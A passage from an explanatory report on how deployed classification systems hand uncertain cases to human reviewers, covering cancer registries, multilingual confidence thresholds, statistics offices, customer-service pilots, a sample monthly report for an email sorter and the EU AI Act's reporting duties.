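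The researchers trained a new version on 1.38 million Kentucky reports and compared it with the Seattle version on 418,166 others. The Seattle version flagged 18.3% of the irrelevant reports and missed 1.0% of the relevant ones. The Kentucky version flagged 9.7% and missed 0.3%, which meant about 23,000 fewer needless reviews and 1,000 fewer missed reports. Changing the Seattle version's threshold would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other, whereas training on local reports reduced both.

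The comparison could miss errors by the Seattle version, which has filtered most of Kentucky's incoming reports since November 2023. Staff don't normally see the reports it rejects, and the researchers left these out of the training data because no person had checked them. As a result, 66% of the training reports were relevant, compared with 37% of the test reports, which did include a sample of the rejected ones. The test counted that whole sample as irrelevant, so any cancer report the Seattle version had wrongly rejected would count in its favour.

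In a blind audit, independent reviewers relabelled 600 of the test reports, including 243 that the Seattle version had rejected, and found that none of the 243 was relevant. By the 3 ÷ n rule, at most about 1.2% of all the rejected reports were relevant. But the test set contained roughly 209,000 rejected reports, so up to about 2,500 relevant ones could have been rejected.

The audit also found that 62 of 300 reports labelled relevant were irrelevant, probably because staff label quickly and keep anything doubtful. Some apparent misses were therefore labelling errors. When the researchers read 30 of the Kentucky version's misses, they found that 26 contained nothing reportable.

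The Seattle version's output also changed while the model stayed the same. Software updates and new data formats from the laboratories altered the text extracted from each report, and the model then flagged 1.8% of the reports it had previously rejected. Someone reading a log that records only the model version would not be able to tell why the output changed.

### One threshold for many languages

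A threshold can also work well on average but badly for particular groups. Yao and colleagues tested three models on the same requests in 51 languages, with a threshold of 0.9. Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, 59% of requests passed in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

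The main problem was unnecessary review, since the error rate among accepted labels was no higher than 8.2% in any language. gpt-6-luna labelled 32% of all Swahili requests correctly but still sent them to a person, compared with 22% of English ones. If reviewers are slow, Swahili speakers wait longer for requests the model had already labelled correctly.

Even when each language had its own threshold, fitted to a 5% error rate, coverage in English was 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages. Translating every request into English first cut the original gap, at a threshold of 0.9, to about one point, but at a 5% error rate coverage in English was still 7 to 14 points higher. The gap wasn't just a result of the non-English requests being translations from English, because it also appeared with requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages. When the models got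 both the original and a human English translation right, they accepted the translation 25 to 33 points more often.

A shared threshold is more dangerous when the model can barely classify text in a language. Vangala and Vangala, whose separate thresholds for Somali news greatly increased human review, also tested tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages absent from the training data. With the shared threshold, their simple classifier's labels were accepted for 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya ones. Only 34% of the accepted Oromo labels and 38% of the Tigrinya ones were right, about what guessing among three options would achieve. With separate thresholds, at least 95% of the tweets in both languages went to a person.

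Vangala and Vangala recommend using 100 to 200 labelled examples per language to set a threshold. Yao and colleagues often needed 300 or more to certify one, mainly because Vangala and Vangala's method provides only the weaker conformal guarantee.

Auditing each language after launch takes even more labels. If 2% of the email company's accepted messages were in Swahili, a random audit of 300 would include about six of them. Showing that the accepted error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 audited messages per language, all without errors, or 3,009 for 51 languages. The company could spread these audits over several months and escalate every message in a language until its audit is complete.

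## What deployed systems report and what a usable report contains

Outsiders can rarely work out how often a deployed system makes mistakes that nobody checks. The organisation usually publishes the share of cases it automates and one accuracy figure, but doesn't specify which cases each covers. The best-documented systems are in cancer registries and statistics offices, and they mostly use smaller text classifiers instead of general language models.

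### Cancer registries

The US National Cancer Institute's (NCI) SEER programme collects data on cancer cases from regional registries. Laboratories send the registries pathology reports as ordinary text, and each report needs codes for the type of cancer and where it started. In March 2024, NCI reported that software was coding 23% to 27% of these reports automatically, with over 98% accuracy, which left about three in four for staff.

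The software is a specialised neural network that abstains when it is unsure. ORNL, the national laboratory that developed it, compares it to ChatGPT but says its architecture is different. The software assigns five codes to each report, including one of 70 sites in the body and one of 626 tissue types. According to HHS's *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in a US government inventory, the output generally includes a confidence score that can be used to tune accuracy. The 23–27% therefore partly reflects how much accuracy the registries chose to require.

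With five codes per report, "98% accurate" could mean that 98% of reports have all five codes right, so one report in 50 contains an error. It could also mean that each code is right 98% of the time, in which case only about 90% of reports (0.98⁵) are entirely right if mistakes are independent. NCI describes the accuracy as "across all data elements", which fits either reading.

The network also scored only 0.33 for tissue type on the macro F1, which weights every category equally, however rare. This is compatible with the 98%, because a system that abstains on rare tumours can be very accurate on the rest. The 98% therefore doesn't show how accurate the network would be if it coded more reports.

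NCI aimed to raise the automatic share to 50% by the end of 2024. In its tests, a language model trained from scratch on SEER reports raised the tissue-type score to 0.37, and a method that processes whole phrases raised it to 0.41. SEER's December 2025 manual, *Screening for Reportability*, describes the same division of labour, in which reports the software can't code go to staff. But the 23–27% figure is more than two years old and may no longer be accurate.

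NCI estimated the saving at about 14,000 hours of work a year across 19 registries, or roughly eight full-time jobs. ORNL reports that the time between diagnosis and report processing fell from 22 months to 14, and that the next goal is two months. That delay covers the whole process, so the coding software may not account for all of the improvement.

NCI tested a related model that detects whether a cancer has spread. The model was right on 90% of 5,389 reports. When it could abstain, it did so on 9% of the reports and was right on 94% of the rest. These rounded figures imply that it would have been wrong on about half of the reports it abstained on, so human review could prevent about one error for every two reports reviewed.

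Hanson (2024) lists two production systems in the registries' project. NCI also describes OncoID, the report filter that created extra work when it moved from Seattle to Kentucky. NCI had trained a version on reports from 2015 to 2020 and found it 99.65% accurate on reports from the next two years, with no sign of decline over time. All the reports came from Seattle, so the test couldn't reveal a problem elsewhere.

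When Hands and colleagues trained a Kentucky version, they chose its settings by workload. They wanted the lowest miss rate that kept needless reviews below 10% of irrelevant reports, and compared three ways of weighting the two kinds of error during training:

| Weighting | Relevant reports missed | Irrelevant reports sent to staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% (about 3,700) | 2.1% (about 5,500) |
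| 15 to 1 | 0.3% (about 460) | 9.7% (about 25,600) |
| 30 to 1 | 0.2% (about 310) | 12.8% (about 33,700) |

Moving from no weighting to a weighting of 15 to 1 adds about six needless reviews for each relevant report it saves. Moving from there to 30 to 1 adds roughly 50 for each, although rounding makes that figure imprecise. Hands and colleagues chose 15 to 1 using the same reports on which they measured the result. This usually makes a result look too good, but with three candidate weightings and 418,166 reports the effect should be tiny.

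At that setting, staff would read about 43% of the test reports. The miss rate varied widely between cancers. The filter missed 0.01% of breast cancer reports and 0.05% of lung cancer reports, and did worst on rare cancers such as those of the tongue and gum.

### Official statistics

For its 2022 household budget survey, Statistics Norway asked people to photograph their receipts or type in what they had bought. Each item needed a code from COICOP, an international classification of household spending. *Forbruksundersøkelsen 2022* (2024) explains that a machine-learning model proposed a code with a probability, and people manually coded items with a probability below 0.52. Statistics Norway set this threshold after checks showed that the model predicted the right code for more than 90% of items. The report does not give the share of items below 0.52, so readers can't calculate coverage.

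If the 90% is an average over all accepted items, it is a poor basis for choosing a threshold. In the email example, if the company accepted every message at 0.70 or above, 92.6% of the labels would be right. But only 78% would be right for messages between 0.70 and 0.85, which is below the break-even point of 85%. People should review those messages, but the easy ones at the top raise the average enough to hide the problem.

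Statistics Norway also uses spot checks to look for systematic errors. It expects most wrong codes to affect rarely bought goods, because staff have checked common goods most often, which has given the model better training data for them.

Fixed rules also sent 26% of purchases to staff, for example when a price was zero or less or a receipt's items did not add up to the total. Staff edited 77% of these, or 20% of all purchases. By comparison, the email reviewer changes about a third of escalated labels. The 26% is not the survey's full intervention rate because it excludes manual coding. Adding the share of purchases coded manually would count some purchases twice.

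Statistics Norway has since tested language models on the same task. According to *Large language models for COICOP classification in Norway's household budget survey* (2026), a free version of ChatGPT coded non-sensitive data about as accurately as a human coder in 2025. Matching this accuracy in a protected environment is difficult because the smaller models that the office could run itself performed less well. The office is still exploring how large a model must be to reach human accuracy and provide a measure of confidence, and how to combine a model with human coders.

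AIML4OS, a European project on machine learning in official statistics, reports the automatic share for four classifications. Its system combines text matching with a neural network:

| What the code describes | Coded automatically | Right code among top five suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 33% | 90% |
| Occupations | 38% | 93% |
| Education | 15% | 82% |
| Industries | 13% | 72% |

The project set the threshold for text matching at 0.91 because this kept errors below 3–4%, which is about the error rate of manual coding. Matching the human error rate is an easy standard to explain, but it doesn't account for the cost of review. An office that counted this cost might accept an error rate slightly higher than its coders'. The 0.91 threshold applies to text-matching scores, so it can't be compared with Norway's 0.52.

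The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is developing a language-model system that asks the respondent, rather than a coder, for help. ONS's *Survey Assist* describes how the system will assign industry codes, and later occupation codes, in a labour force survey. Some answers, such as "primary school", match a code directly. If a respondent writes only "school", Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash generates follow-up questions, and the system uses the replies to choose a code.

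Asking at once makes sense because ONS can't go back to respondents after they submit the survey. Once the system is live, ONS does not plan to have people check the codes because there would be too many. Instead, it will regularly run the system on a fixed set of correctly coded answers, which can detect a change in the model but not a new kind of answer. The system was still in development when ONS described it. ONS Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI* presents the system's underlying classifier as a proof of concept that needs more work before use in official statistics.

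Denmark, Sweden and Finland have used language models to help move their business registers to a new industry classification. *Nordic Approaches to AI Supported Economic Activity Classification after NACE Rev. 2.1* describes a mixture of methods that also included fixed rules, surveys and expert checks. A single accuracy figure for such a mixture wouldn't show how well the language models performed, so a report needs to give the share of cases each method handled and its error rate.

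### Customer service

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a pilot in one company's customer-service division, where doubtful queries went to stronger models instead of people. The system processed about 5,000 queries a day for eight weeks. For each query, a small classifier picked the cheapest of four models that seemed good enough. If the average uncertainty of the answer's tokens was too high, the system sent the query to the next stronger model.

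Guo and colleagues set the uncertainty limits with a conformal method, using 500 labelled examples for each task and model. They aimed for the system to accept poor answers on fewer than 5% of queries, and in the pilot it did so on 4.8%. The cheapest model handled 44.2% of queries and the most expensive 9.7%. The study does not report how often people intervened, and neither share measures this.

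Two senior agents then judged 500 random responses. They found 91% acceptable, 6.4% marginal and 2.6% unacceptable, compared with 1.8% before. Because only 13 were unacceptable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.4%, so the audit can't show whether quality fell. At 2.6%, about 130 customers a day would get an unacceptable response. The company accepted the apparent increase to cut computing costs by 58%.

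The fall in the slowest response times from 1,847 to 387 milliseconds comes from a simulation, although the paper's summary also lists it among the pilot's results. The pilot itself measured a 23% fall in the average time to a first response. Partway through, the team switched to a cheaper top model for classification queries, so the eight-week averages combine two systems. The pilot handled only part of the traffic and had no randomised comparison.

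Companies' announcements usually give less detail. In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. A chat can be handled without being resolved, and the figure covers only chats. Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, which is better evidence that customers got what they needed.

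In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. This does not prove that the assistant did badly on the chats it handled. An assistant can handle most simple requests well while customers with difficult ones struggle to reach a person, and an average over all chats would not reveal the problem.

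Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs in August 2025. The bank had said a new voice bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said call volumes were rising and staff were working overtime. The bank then admitted it still needed the roles. The reported reduction is hard to interpret without the total number of calls, because the number reaching staff can grow even while a bot answers thousands.

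### Review that loosens with experience

An organisation can also tie the amount of review to how many cases an AI has already handled. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne creams. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 400 patients, physicians review prescriptions after they are issued, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

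Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% under the 3 ÷ n rule. After 500 cases without errors, it would be about 0.6%. Whether 3% is low enough to end prior approval depends on how much harm a wrong prescription could do. That harm is probably less for a skin cream than for most drugs.

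This schedule sets the physician review rate regardless of the AI's confidence. An escalation rate would measure how often the AI declines to prescribe and refers the patient to a doctor. Either rate can be high while the other is low, so a useful report would give both for each stage, along with the number of prescriptions that physicians changed.

### Comparing the published figures

The systems differ in what they count as well as in how much they automate:

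| System | Kind of model | When a person handles a case | Share without a person | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEER coding | Text classifier | Model abstains | 23–27% of reports | Over 98% accuracy |
| Kentucky filter, in testing | Text classifier | Model flags a report as relevant | About 57% of reports | 0.3% of relevant reports missed |
| Norway's budget survey | Machine-learning classifier | Probability below 0.52 or a failed check | Not given | Over 90% of items right |
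| Survey Assist, before launch | Language model | Never, once live | All responses, as planned | Not given |
| RouteNLP pilot | Text classifier and language models | Not given | Not given | 2.6% of responses unacceptable |

These systems' automatic shares are not a fair basis for ranking them. Survey Assist would have the highest share because ONS has ruled out manual checking, and SEER's is low partly because the registries require high accuracy. The figures for coding agents were not comparable either, because one counted blocked actions and another counted interrupted chats.

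The reviewers' measured success rate is the figure most often missing, and it can matter more than the model's accuracy. Suppose SEER's software codes 25% of reports and gets 2% of those wrong, which is 0.5% of all reports. If staff get 5% of the remaining reports wrong, their errors affect another 3.75% of all reports, more than seven times as many. Doubling the software's error rate would then add fewer errors than a one-percentage-point drop in the staff's success rate.

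Kentucky's blind audit comes closest to measuring how often reviewers are right, but staff there deliberately keep anything doubtful, so its result doesn't show how often careful reviewers would succeed. Even the READY study of clinical audits had to assume how often its reviewers would be right.

### A report for the email system

A usable report lets readers recalculate the system error rate and judge whether it applies to their own cases. The table shows what the email company could publish for one month. The entries come from the running example, with a few more invented details.

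| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One incoming email |
| Period and case mix | November 2026; 10,000 emails, 50% with confidence of 0.95 or above and 15% below 0.70 |
| Version | Model, prompt and label list, each with a version number; no changes during the month |
| Confidence signal | Average token probability of the label; AUROC 0.84 |
| Threshold | 0.85, the cheapest of five options on labelled emails |
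| Held-out test | 43 errors in 1,000 accepted emails; upper bound 5.5%, limit 6% |
| Intervention rate | 30%, or 3,000 emails, all escalated by the threshold |
| Accepted error rate | 4.3%, from 13 errors in 300 audited emails; 95% interval 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Reviewer success rate | 95%, from 190 right in 200 rechecked escalations; 95% interval 91% to 98% |
| System error rate | 4.5%; 95% interval about 2.7% to 6.4% |
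| Cost per email | $1.20 for reviews, $1.80 for remaining errors and $0.12 for the audit |
| Waiting time | 10 minutes on average during working hours |

The interval for the accepted error rate is wide because the audit is small. Its upper end is slightly above the 6.8% upper bound given earlier for the same audit, because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions. A reader who saw only "4.3%" might conclude that the system meets a 5% limit, which this audit can't establish.

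The interval for the system error rate reflects uncertainty from both the audit of accepted emails and the recheck of escalated ones. The audit contributes more because accepted emails make up 70% of the total. Doubling the audit to 600 emails would narrow the margin of error from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.5, while doubling the recheck to 400 would narrow it only to 1.7. The company should therefore spend any extra checking time on accepted emails first.

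The total cost is $3.12 per email, compared with $5.52 without any fallback. Readers could easily confuse this total with the $4 cost of a review, which applies only to the 30% of emails that a person handles. Publishing each part of the total separately lets another organisation substitute its own wages and error costs. If the company rechecks its reviewers every month, it should add that cost to the total.

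The waiting time is an estimate from a queue model with two reviewers. About 20 escalated emails arrive each working hour, and each takes 4.5 minutes to review, so the reviewers are busy 75% of the time. If arrivals and review times vary at random, an email takes 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.75²), or about 10 minutes, from arrival to the end of its review. The company should replace this estimate with measured times and report nights and weekends separately, because an email that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday, which an average for working hours would miss.

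Other organisations can use these entries to test whether the result would hold for them. If their reviewers were right on only 85% of escalated emails, the system error rate would be 7.5% instead of 4.5%. If their emails were harder and the report included the error rate in each confidence band, they could apply those rates to their own mix. The company should also publish separate results for important groups, such as each language, with the number of cases behind them. If a group has only six audited emails, the company should list its error rate as unknown, even if all six were handled correctly.

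If the model, prompt or threshold changes during the month, the company should report the periods before and after separately. It should do the same when it changes a definition, such as whether an email released without being opened counts as reviewed, because readers may otherwise mistake a change in counting for an improvement in the system.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of these figures, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. An ordinary email sorter would not normally count as high-risk.

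Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy and the relevant metrics. Article 13 also requires them to describe human oversight and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The Act sets no general minimum accuracy, and an organisation could declare accuracy over all cases without giving the error rate among the cases that nobody checks.

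Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use such systems must assign competent, trained people to oversee them and generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties would help an organisation collect the figures in the email report, but they do not require it to publish an intervention rate, a measured reviewer success rate, the cost per case or the waiting time.

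The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The current version of the Act gives the date that applies to each type of system.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers some decisions that are not high-risk under the AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention. An organisation might count these requests, but the count would differ from a fallback's intervention rate because the person affected,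 rather than the system, starts the review.

A standard form does not guarantee useful numbers. The UK government's public record for Survey Assist has headings for human review and model performance. Under model performance, the Office for National Statistics describes its instructions to the model and the tests it plans to run, but gives no accuracy figure.
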